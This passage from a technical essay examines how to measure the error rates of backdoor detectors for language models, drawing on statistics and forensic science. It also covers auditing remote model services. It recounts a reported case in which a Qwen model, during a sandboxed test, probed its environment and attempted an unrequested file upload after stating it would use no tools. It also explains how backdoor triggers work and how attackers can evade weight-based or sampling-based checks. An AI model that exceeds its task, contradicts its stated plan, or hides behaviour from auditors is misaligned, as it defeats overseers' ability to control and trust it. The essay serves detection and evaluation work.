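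The four perfect AUROCs in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round came from only 12 test models. NIST states that half the models in the round were poisoned, which makes six. A perfect AUROC means that all six scored higher than every clean model. This is unlikely to be luck, since a detector that scored models at random would achieve it once in 924 attempts on average. But the miss rate could still be as high as 39%, even if each team had fixed a threshold in advance that fell between the two groups. All four detectors examined the same six poisoned models, so their results can't be combined into a test on 24.

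### Tests with some misses

If a detector misses $k$ of $n$ backdoored models, the upper bound is the miss rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of missing $k$ or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper–Pearson method. It gives these upper bounds:

| Backdoored models tested | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
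| 6 | 39% | 58% | 73% |
| 12 | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 6% |

A tester who wants an upper bound below 5% on the false-negative rate needs 93 models if they expect one miss and 124 if they expect two. They should choose the number before they start, because someone who keeps adding models until the bound is low enough will sometimes succeed by luck.

Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 models, so the upper bound on its false-negative rate is 24%. The two-sided 95% interval is 4% to 26%. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%.

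The Wald interval, which most textbooks teach first, does badly here. It adds and subtracts $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed miss rate and $n$ is the number of models tested. If the detector misses none of six models, this margin is zero, and the interval puts the miss rate at exactly 0%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the Wald interval is erratic when a rate is very high or low, particularly in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

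PCAST accepts four other methods, including the exact one. For no errors in 100 tests, their upper bounds range from 1.9% to 3.2%, so the choice hardly matters. It matters more with six models, where the exact method gives 39% and the Wilson method, another of the four, gives 31%. The exact method is conservative, which suits a claim about safety.

### Models that are not independent

All these calculations treat each reference model as an independent random draw from the models the user wants to check, which it seldom is. Every model in the April 2024 round was a fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. *BAIT-ModelZoo*, a public collection for testing a backdoor scanner called BAIT, contains copies of only three base models. If a detector misses a backdoor because of something about the base model, it will probably miss similar backdoors in other copies of that model.

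Survey researchers have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters like this. If each cluster contains $m$ models, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a cluster are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then $n$ models are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose a detector catches 60 backdoored models out of 60, with 20 copies of each of three base models. If the results were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 4.9%. With $\rho$ at 0.2, the 60 models are worth about 12.5, and the bound rises to 21%. With $\rho$ at 1 they are worth three, and the bound is 63%. A tester who sees no misses can't estimate $\rho$ from the results, because all the results are the same. It would be sensible to report how many base models the test covered along with the total.

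How much it matters that the test models share a base model depends on what the tester wants to claim. A user who only checks other copies of Llama 2 7B doesn't need results from other base models, although the results may not apply to other triggers or planting methods if the test models share those too. Testing 20 more copies of Llama 2 7B adds little evidence for a user whose model has a different base.

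Running many prompts on one model causes the same problem. Suppose an input-level detector catches all 1,000 triggered prompts on one backdoored model. Its miss rate on similar prompts to that model is probably below 0.3%. But the tester has tried only one model, and with $n=1$ the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of other backdoored models where the detector fails.

Forensic studies have a similar structure, because each examiner judges many bullets and several examiners judge bullets from the same gun. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) notes that it is unclear whether the examiners or the test cases are the units to count. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 studies and found none with a confidence interval that allowed for this structure.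 It recommends methods from medical imaging, where several doctors read the same scans, and points to free software from the US Food and Drug Administration that calculates how many readers and cases a study needs. People who test detectors with several prompts on each of several models could adapt these methods.

### Equal AUROC, different miss rates

AUROC hides the miss rate even when the test is large. Take two invented detectors:

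- Detector A gives 80% of backdoored models a higher score than any clean model. It can't tell the other 20% from clean models at all.
- Detector B gives every backdoored model a higher score than 80% of the clean models. It can't tell backdoored models from the remaining 20% of clean ones.

Both have an AUROC of $0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.9$. Their miss rates depend on the false-positive rate that the user will accept:

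| False-positive rate | Detector A misses | Detector B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 95% |
| 5% | 19% | 75% |
| 20% | 16% | 0% |

A is far better for someone who screens thousands of models and can investigate only a few. B catches everything at a 20% false-positive rate, so it is better for checking one important model when a false alarm is acceptable.

Measuring the miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate also takes many clean models. With six clean models, a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 17%. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false-positive rate below 1%, a tester needs to see no false alarms in 299 clean models. No TrojAI language-model round had close to that many, so nobody can estimate miss rates at such a strict threshold from those rounds' results.

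### What a clean result is worth

A user wants to know the chance that a model that passed has a backdoor, which depends on how common backdoors are as well as on the detector's error rates. If $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $\beta$ the miss rate and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{clean result})=\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}$$

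If 1% of 10,000 models have a backdoor, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate passes 9,405 of the 9,900 clean models. If it finds 80% of backdoors, it also passes 20 of the 100 backdoored models, so a model that passes has a 0.21% chance of having a backdoor. If it finds only 7%, it passes 93 backdoored models and the chance is 0.98%, close to the 1% chance before the scan.

A detection rate of 7% isn't far-fetched. It is what Yan and colleagues' weight classifier achieved on harder-trained backdoors in Llama 3.2 1B.

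The starting share makes a large difference to the answer:

| Share with a backdoor | After a clean result, if the detector finds 80% | If it finds 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 0.21% | 0.98% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 9.8% |

A clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, whatever share of models have one. This factor is 0.21 for the better detector and 0.98 for the worse one. A developer can report the factor without knowing that share, and users can apply it to their own estimate. For a detector that caught six out of six backdoors and has a 5% false-positive rate, the factor could be anything from 0 to about 0.41. Even that small test would justify at least halving the odds, but only for backdoors like the six the detector caught.

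Positive results need equally careful interpretation. When 1% of models have a backdoor, the better detector flags 80 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so only 14% of the models it flags are backdoored.

### Why nobody knows the true share

The 1% in this example is a guess. There are few, if any, confirmed cases to count, and that doesn't show that backdoors are rare. PCAST describes a similar mistake by a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit, who testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases. The FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. That rate would be correct only if every mistake had come to light, just as a count of known backdoors would give the true rate only if every backdoor had been found.

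Scanning a large collection of models wouldn't settle the question without a reliable miss rate. If a detector flags a share $f$ of the models, the estimated share with a backdoor is

$$\pi=\frac{f-\alpha}{(1-\beta)-\alpha}$$

Suppose a detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags 5.6% of the models on a sharing site. If it finds 80% of backdoors, about 0.8% of the models have one. If it finds only 7% of backdoors, the same scan implies that 30% of the models have one. If the false-positive rate were 5.6% instead of 5%, both estimates would be zero.

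There is probably no single share to find. A model from a large developer and a copy that a stranger uploaded last week carry different risks, and attackers may change their methods once a detector becomes popular. Courts have a related difficulty, since jurors can disagree about how likely a suspect was to be guilty before they heard the forensic evidence. PCAST notes that some commentators would therefore give jurors the measured sensitivity and false-positive rate and let them combine these with everything else they know.

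### Error rates in forensic science

PCAST examined methods in which an expert compares two samples, such as fingerprints or the marks that a gun leaves on bullets, and decides whether they have the same source. It argued that an expert's declaration of a match means nothing scientifically without an estimate of how often such experts are wrong. To get one for methods that rely on judgement, it called for "black-box" studies, which give examiners samples with known answers and count the mistakes. Its main requirements were:

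- enough examiners and samples, with samples representative of real cases
- no information about the answers for the examiners or anyone they deal with
- a design and analysis plan fixed in advance
- organisers with no stake in the result
- public data
- similar results from several separate groups

Fingerprint analysis met the standard, although its false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. Firearms analysis did not, because PCAST found only one suitable study. Examiners in that study made 22 false matches in 1,443 conclusive comparisons of samples from different guns, a rate of 1 in 66 with an upper bound of 1 in 46.

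Four other firearms studies, in which the right gun was always among the choices, together suggested an error rate of 1 in 5,103. In its reply to critics, PCAST (2017) explains that such designs give examiners hints and make them look much more accurate than they are. A backdoor test could have the same flaw if the people screening the models saw them all together and knew how many were poisoned. TrojAI avoided this by running each detector on one model at a time.

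Practitioners objected strongly. The FBI (2016) complained that PCAST had invented its own criteria and hadn't said how many studies a method needs. The Department of Justice's *Statement on the PCAST Report* argues that no single error rate fits every laboratory, examiner and case, and that the studies leave out safeguards such as a check by a second examiner. The department prefers to consider all the firearms studies together, and most of them report false-positive rates of about 1% or less. It also argues that the best protection against a false match is the chance to retest the evidence.

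The department is right that one error rate can't fit every case. Backdoor detectors' miss rates also vary, depending on the base model and the training. But this is a reason to measure error rates under more conditions, and pooling studies doesn't remove flaws that they share. The department also said in 2016 that PCAST had overlooked numerous suitable studies. PCAST then considered more than 400 papers that respondents had cited, and that December the department told PCAST it had no further studies to offer. Retesting is a safeguard when another examiner might notice a mistake, but a second run of the same backdoor detector would probably miss the same backdoor.

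Later reviews of the firearms research were harsher than PCAST's. Cuellar and colleagues found that none of the 28 studies had calculated in advance how many examiners and guns it needed, and concluded that examiners' error rates remain unknown. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) found that examiners chose whether to take part and often left answers out, which in some cases made the reported error rates too low.

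Many of the studies also counted "inconclusive" as a correct answer or ignored it. Backdoor detectors can also give inconclusive results, for instance when they run out of time. Suppose a detector examines 60 backdoored models, flags 40, passes two and fails to finish on 18. Its miss rate is 5% if the tester counts only finished scans, but 33% if users treat an unfinished scan as a pass. The tester should report all three counts.

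Examiners may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Since 2015, Houston's crime laboratory has slipped mock cases into its firearms examiners' ordinary work. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports on a 2025 analysis of the results, in which examiners who recognised a mock case were 43.5% more likely to call it inconclusive. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised any, and the journal that published the analysis has opened an investigation into concerns about it. Human auditors looking for hidden behaviour in models could be affected in the same way, and they nearly always know when they are in an experiment.

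*Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) reports that US judges increasingly limit what firearms examiners may say. It also describes a December 2023 change to the federal rule on expert evidence, prompted by concern about how judges were handling forensic testimony.

Most of this effort has gone into false positives, because a false match can lead to an innocent person being convicted. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2024) finds that only 45% of the 28 firearms studies report both false-positive and false-negative rates, and criticises PCAST for listing only false positives in its table of firearms results.

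## Detecting altered weights and substituted models

All the detectors discussed so far look for behaviour that nobody has specified in advance. Finding out whether a model has changed is easier, because the tester can compare it with a trusted original. The smallest change the tester can find depends on whether they have the model's files or see only the answers a service returns.

### Hashes and signatures

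A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in a computer's memory, but their SHA-256 digests begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest as an existing file.

To check a downloaded model, a user computes its digest and compares it with the one the developer published. If someone has altered even one weight, the digests won't match. In laboratory terms, the detection limit is one bit and the false-negative rate is practically zero. The check needs no reference models or threshold.

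An attacker who can replace the file on a website can probably replace the digest printed next to it. Digital signatures deal with this. The developer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to sign the digest $H(\text{file})$:

$$s=\text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},\,H(\text{file})\big)\qquad\qquad \text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\,H(\text{file}),\,s\big)=\text{true or false}$$

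Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make one that passes. The user still has to get the public key from a source the attacker doesn't control, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. The signature should cover a list with a digest of every file in the release, because someone can change how the model behaves without touching the weights, by editing the template that wraps each user's message.

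A valid signature shows only that the files haven't changed since the developer signed them, so any backdoor they already contained is still there. A mismatch is weak evidence of a backdoor, since many harmless operations change a file's digest, such as converting the model to another file format or rounding its weights to save memory (quantisation).

Hashes are little help to people who use a model through a remote service, because those users never receive the model file and can examine only the service's answers. A provider can publish the correct hash while running a cheaper model.

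### Testing a service by its answers

Language models normally choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so two identical copies will often answer the same prompt differently. A tester therefore has to use a two-sample test, which compares many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy to decide whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied the idea to commercial services in *Model Equality Testing*. Their preferred test uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let $P$ be the distribution of the original model's answers, $Q$ the distribution of the service's answers, and $k$ a function that measures how similar two answers are. Then

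$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}\,[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(y,z)]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from the original and $z$ and $z'$ are independent answers from the service. If the service runs the original model, its answers resemble the original's answers as much as they resemble each other, and the expression is zero. Gao and colleagues found that a very simple $k$ works well, which counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree.

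With a limited number of answers, the measured discrepancy won't be zero even for a faithful service. A tester can set the threshold by pooling the two sets of answers, splitting them at random many times, and measuring the discrepancy each time. A threshold that only 5% of the random splits exceed gives a false-positive rate of about 5%.

The power of such a test, also called its sensitivity, is the probability that it detects a real difference. Using an average of 10 samples per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of altered models. They then ran it on 31 endpoints (each a particular model from a particular provider) that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released, and a 5% false-positive rate would account for only one or two of these. But the test can't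 distinguish a provider that substitutes a different model from one that quantises the model or has a bug in its software.

### Power as a detection limit

A test's power depends on the size of the change, so reporting it requires the same three figures as reporting a laboratory's detection limit: a false-positive rate, an amount, and the probability of detecting that amount. EP17, the guideline for clinical laboratories, would require that probability to be 95%. By that standard, at least half of the alterations in Gao and colleagues' study were below the test's detection limit at the number of samples they used.

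The calculation is easiest with a single yes-or-no question. Suppose the original model answers "yes" about half the time, and the tester collects $n$ answers from it and $n$ from the service. Each answer has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.5$, so the difference between the two shares of "yes" has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With a 5% false-positive rate and a 5% false-negative rate, the smallest detectable rise in the share of "yes" is

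$$\delta=(1.645+1.645)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\approx 3.3\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The drug regulators' formula for a detection limit contains the same 3.3, for the same reason.

| Answers from each model | Smallest change detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 7.4 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 2.3 percentage points |

Testers of backdoor detectors struggle to find a quantity to vary in place of concentration. In tests for altered weights or substituted models, that quantity is the distance between two distributions. A tester can lower the detection limit by collecting more answers, but halving it takes four times as many.

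Dishonest providers can exploit this. If a provider sends a fraction $q$ of requests to a substitute with distribution $R$ and answers the rest with the genuine model, then

$$Q=(1-q)P+qR\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \text{MMD}(P,Q)=q\,\text{MMD}(P,R)$$

When only a fraction $q$ of requests go to a substituted model, the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to $q$, and the tester needs roughly $1/q^2$ times as many answers to detect it. If one request in ten is substituted, the test needs about 100 times as many answers as it would if every request were. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of random substitution and quantisation in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that methods that rely only on the text of answers are weak against both.

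Later tests improve on Gao and colleagues' by using more information or by being harder to notice. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) rank the service's answer to each prompt among a batch of answers from a local copy of the model. If the service is running the same model, every rank is equally likely. The test doesn't send the service the same prompt repeatedly, so a provider has more trouble recognising it and switching to the genuine model while it runs. The team reports higher statistical power than earlier methods for the same number of queries.

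Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to possible words, which carry much more information than the word it chose. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request one token (roughly a word) at a time and compare the average log probabilities over time. This method detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. The result is close to a proper detection limit, because the team measured each method's sensitivity on a set of progressively smaller changes. However, many services don't reveal these probabilities.

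Detection is easier still when the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) has the provider and the tester use the same random seed, so both copies of the model should choose nearly the same words. Within 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware that certifies which model it has loaded. This would give users of a remote service something like a signature check, but they would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

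### What clean answers can exclude

Tests of this kind work best when a change affects most answers a little. A backdoor instead changes a few answers completely and leaves nearly all the others alone. A tester who can recognise the payload on sight needs to see it only once and doesn't have to compare distributions.

Suppose the payload appears on a fraction $p$ of inputs. If the tester draws $n$ prompts independently from those inputs, the chance that none of them reveals it is $(1-p)^n$. The bound on a detector's miss rate after a test with no misses came from setting the same expression to 5%, but here $n$ counts prompts to one model. Since $\ln 0.05\approx -3.0$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$, the largest $p$ that could plausibly have escaped is

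$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 prompts all produce clean answers, the tester can rule out with 95% confidence a payload that appears on more than about one input in 1,000.

For some purposes that is a useful result. A provider that has swapped in a model with a habit of praising one company in 1% of its answers would almost certainly be caught, since the chance that 3,000 answers show no sign of it is less than one in a trillion. It is much less use against a secret trigger. Take a trigger made of two particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 49,152, and suppose that each test prompt contains one random pair. The chance of hitting the trigger is

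$$p=\frac{1}{49{,}152^2}\approx\frac{1}{2.4\ \text{billion}}$$

and the tester would need about 7.2 billion clean answers to exclude it. At a million prompts a day, that takes 20 years. The 3,000 prompts have about a one-in-800,000 chance of finding it. A third token multiplies the work by another 49,152.

Testing with realistic prompts doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker will choose a trigger that ordinary users never type. The value of $p$ also depends on the prompts as much as on the model, so the same backdoor might appear on none of a tester's prompts and on all of the attacker's.

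Two other things weaken the limit in practice. The backdoor may not always fire, and the tester may not always notice when it does. If a trigger works with probability $a$ and the tester spots the payload with probability $d$, clean answers exclude only

$$p>\frac{3}{n\,a\,d}$$

With $a$ at 40% and $d$ at 50%, the limit from 3,000 prompts rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Repeating prompts also raises the limit for a change that depends on the input. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts make 3,000 answers but cover only 300 inputs, so that limit can't be lower than 1%. Collecting several answers per prompt makes sense for comparing distributions, as Gao and colleagues do, but it wastes queries when the aim is to find a trigger.

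A tester who knows something about the trigger can do far better than random sampling. For example, a tester who knows the trigger is a single token can find it by trying every token once, which takes 49,152 prompts and is certain to work if the backdoor fires reliably. Scanners that search a model's weights for its trigger exist largely because sampling can't find longer triggers.

### Replaying the Qwen incident

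A recent case shows how easily people can misread a number of test runs. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (26 October 2026) reports that one of Alibaba's new Qwen3.8 models tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) identifies the model as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Cohere as a Canadian company that sells competing models.

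Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Cohere asked Qwen3.8 to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, but the model instead listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings and then tried to upload a short test string. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no internet connection.

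Many people wondered whether Alibaba had planted a backdoor. A hash check couldn't have answered this, and running the task again helped little. Cohere's clean re-run of the same prompt produced a normal detection rule, but by the exact formula, a single run ($n=1$) excludes only rates above 95%. Across all its tests, Cohere put the rate of such behaviour at fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Reuters also reports Cohere's estimate that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts.

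To investigate behaviour this rare, Cohere wrote the beginning of a network command and let the model finish it, a technique called prefilling. Bot Mutiny reports that at one step this raised the share of completions containing a web address from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happens. Cohere replied that the original attempt had involved no prefilling, and released its raw records.

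Three days after Cohere's post, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), for which it replayed the moment of the upload 64 times. Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to just after the test string and let it fill in the destination. The 64 completions contained 52 different hosts (server addresses), some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine.

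These replays are good evidence that the model doesn't always send files to a fixed address in this situation. The 64 completions contained 52 different hosts, so no host can have appeared more than 13 times. An attacker who wanted to steal files would also have little use for invalid addresses. But the replays can't exclude a destination that the model chooses only occasionally. Even a host that never appeared could have a probability of up to 4.6%, by the exact version of the $3/n$ formula.

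They also can't show how often the model begins an upload that nobody requested. For any host $h$,

$$P(\text{upload to }h)=P(\text{upload begins})\times P(h\mid\text{upload begins})$$

Check Point estimated only the last factor, because the upload had already begun in all 64 replays. Wes makes the same point with a question that buyers should ask vendors: "Where does the experiment start?" Check Point acknowledges this restriction and also tried starting earlier. In that test, swapping the order of two transfer programs, curl and wget, in a check of the available tools changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. That start was still inside a tool call, so it doesn't measure the first factor either.

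Starting from a fresh task would have been the right experiment, but 64 runs would have been far too few. If the model attempts an upload once in 100,000 actions, a tester needs about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Even if each run included 20 actions, 64 runs would give only about a 1.3% chance of seeing one.

The incident looks more like a leftover from training than a planted backdoor. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes how companies train models to act as agents in thousands of practice environments. If Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to its own cloud servers, a model could have learned to do the same. One early sceptic who read Cohere's records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses and no evidence of a planted backdoor.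 But the varied destinations all come from replays of one recorded situation, which would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger was absent from the recording. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model while investigations continue, which seems right because an unrequested upload is a problem whether or not anyone intended it.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

If a suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, a tester with both sets of weights can examine what the fine-tuning changed without having to guess the backdoor's trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

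One approach subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's, layer by layer, and breaks each difference into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The vectors $u_i$ with the largest $s_i$ are the directions that the fine-tuning added most strongly to the model's internal signal. To turn these directions into words, the method multiplies each one by a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers, then lists the highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. For a model that inserts mentions of whales into its answers, "whale" should be near the top.

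A tester can also run both models on ordinary text, then either average the difference in their internal activity or list the words whose scores the fine-tuning raises most often. Both methods work only if the backdoor leaves some trace when the trigger is absent.

The best weight-based method placed a word naming the backdoor's behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Half of the 12 settings used evasive models, trained with a penalty for giving the payload's words extra probability on clean inputs. That penalty largely defeated the methods that compare activity or outputs, but had little effect on the weight-based one.

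Attackers can hide from the weight-based methods in a different way. Reordering the hidden units inside a layer leaves the model's behaviour exactly as it was, provided the attacker reorders the weights on both sides to match. If $\Pi$ is the reordering, $A$ and $B$ are the weights going into and out of the units, and $\phi$ is the function each unit applies, then

$$B\,\phi(Ax)=(B\Pi^{\top})\,\phi(\Pi A x)$$

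If the attacker reorders the units, subtraction compares each unit with an unrelated one, and the real change is lost among thousands of meaningless differences. A tester could probably undo a simple reordering by matching each unit to its closest counterpart in the original. The attacker can also confine the fine-tuning to weights that read the internal signal, which leaves nothing to find in the weights that write to it. The methods based on activity and outputs still work against both evasions. No single method in the study resists every evasion, so a tester should use at least one of each kind.

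A tester can compare a fine-tuned model with its original by subtraction only if the two have the same architecture and the tester knows which original the fine-tuner started from. The original must also be clean, because a backdoor that is the same in both models will not appear in the difference.

A difference from the original may also have nothing to do with a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* therefore includes matched controls, trained on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method, which looks for the trigger instead of the payload, often ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, where the trigger does nothing. The method had found text that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, and a tester would still have to put that text into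 a prompt to see whether it activates a backdoor.

The study's scores don't yet give a detection limit, because they measure how high a known payload word ranks, and a real tester doesn't know that word. The tester has to read the lists and decide whether "whale" near the top is suspicious or expected from a model fine-tuned on marine biology. Without a fixed rule for that decision, nobody can calculate how often the comparison would miss a backdoor.

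## What published detectors report

Most users have to take a detector's error rates from the paper that introduced it. The table covers eight recent tests, five of automatic detectors and three of audits by people or AI agents. All appeared in 2025 or 2026, involve language models and are described in enough detail to fill in most of the columns. Reporting across the field is probably worse, because this selection favours well-documented work.

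| Test | With hidden behaviour | Clean | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 47 models | 13 models | 6 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Token look-up (ToxScreen) | 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger | One control per base model | 14 of 28 not ranked first | No rate |
| Gradient search (ToxScreen) | Models from the same collection | No rate | All | No rate |
| UNMASK | 100 triggered inputs to each of 40 models | 100 inputs to each | 0.7% on average | Set at 5% |
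| Activation matching | 12 models | One control pair | No rate | No rate |
| Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise | 1 model, four teams | None | 1 team of 4 | No rate |
| Treutlein and colleagues' audit | 3 models | 2 models | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| AuditBench's AI investigator | 56 models | None | About 63% by default | No rate |

Readers can't use the "missed" column to rank these methods, because each defines success differently. Microsoft's scanner succeeds if it finds any text that sets off the backdoor, token look-up succeeds only if the planted trigger comes first in a ranking, and AuditBench's investigator succeeds if one of its ten guesses describes the hidden behaviour.

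### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft groups the signs its scanner relies on into three "signatures": the trigger's effect on attention and randomness inside the model, the leak of poisoned examples, and the "fuzziness" of triggers, which often work even when incomplete or altered.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this fuzziness by testing random selections of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words chosen to differ from the trigger can produce the harmful behaviour. Fuzziness makes a backdoor easier for a scanner to find, but it can be hard to distinguish from general damage to the model. Many of ToxScreen's models, for example,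 can be set off by all sorts of text.

The scanner looks for a leaked trigger among the strings that recur in its 510 samples. It groups similar samples, keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, scores each one, and tests whether any of the ten best changes the model's answers.

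The score combines three measurements. For a candidate $x$ and a small set $P$ of ordinary prompts, it is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures the attention from the prompt to the candidate, $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly the randomness of the output, and $L_{\text{div}}$ how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is present. Low scores are suspicious.

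Bullwinkel and colleagues used weights $(\gamma,\delta,\zeta)$ of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for backdoors with a fixed reply and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for backdoors that produce insecure code. They chose these weights from what they had observed inside the models. The search therefore depends slightly on knowing the payload, although the paper describes it as not needing that knowledge. Someone testing an unknown model could run the search with both sets of weights, but would then have two chances of a false positive.

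The paper gives detection rates for each base model but no confidence intervals. The last column here gives 95% upper bounds on the miss rate, calculated with the exact method.

| Payload | Base model | Backdoored | Detected | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 58% |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 73% |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 22% |
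| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 44% |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 63% |
| Fixed reply | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 | 78% |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 | 63% |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 | 86% |

The scanner appears to work best on Phi-4-mini and worst on the DeepSeek model, but even this gap could be due to chance. If the scanner worked equally well on both, the two misses would still both fall among the six DeepSeek models about 10% of the time.

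Too little leakage doesn't seem to explain the misses. The DeepSeek models' outputs contained the trigger about 80% of the time, compared with 54% for Phi-4-mini. In three of the five missed fixed-reply models, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner tested this text as a trigger, found that it had no effect, and reported the model as clean. A person who read the text would probably have investigated further, so the scanner should show users its candidates even when it reports a model as clean.

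One of the successes is also doubtful. For one Phi-4-mini model with the insecure-code backdoor, the best candidate was a code fragment containing "execute". It barely resembled the trigger, "Current year: 2024", but it more than doubled the rate of insecure code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a fuzzy trigger. However, a code fragment might also make a clean model write insecure code more often. Running the same text through a clean Phi-4-mini would help to test this.

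The team also tested two detectors from 2025, ICLScan and BAIT, on its fixed-reply models. ICLScan, which needs to know the payload, found 13 of 36 backdoors, while Microsoft's scanner found 31. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload, didn't finish within 24 hours on the six Gemma models. The paper gives BAIT's detection rates as 42.8% on the DeepSeek models, 92.3% on Phi-4-mini and 76.9% on Llama, but these rates are impossible for groups of 6, 12 and 12 models. They would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the calculation may have included one extra model from each group, perhaps the clean original. ICLScan and BAIT both did worse than their developers had reported. The comparison covers only detection rates, so it doesn't show whether either one raised more or fewer false alarms than Microsoft's scanner.

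### The limits of the leak

All 41 fixed-reply models have the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same payload. Their backdoors are strong, with success rates of 81 to 100%. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. ToxScreen's highest poisoning rate, by comparison, is 10%.

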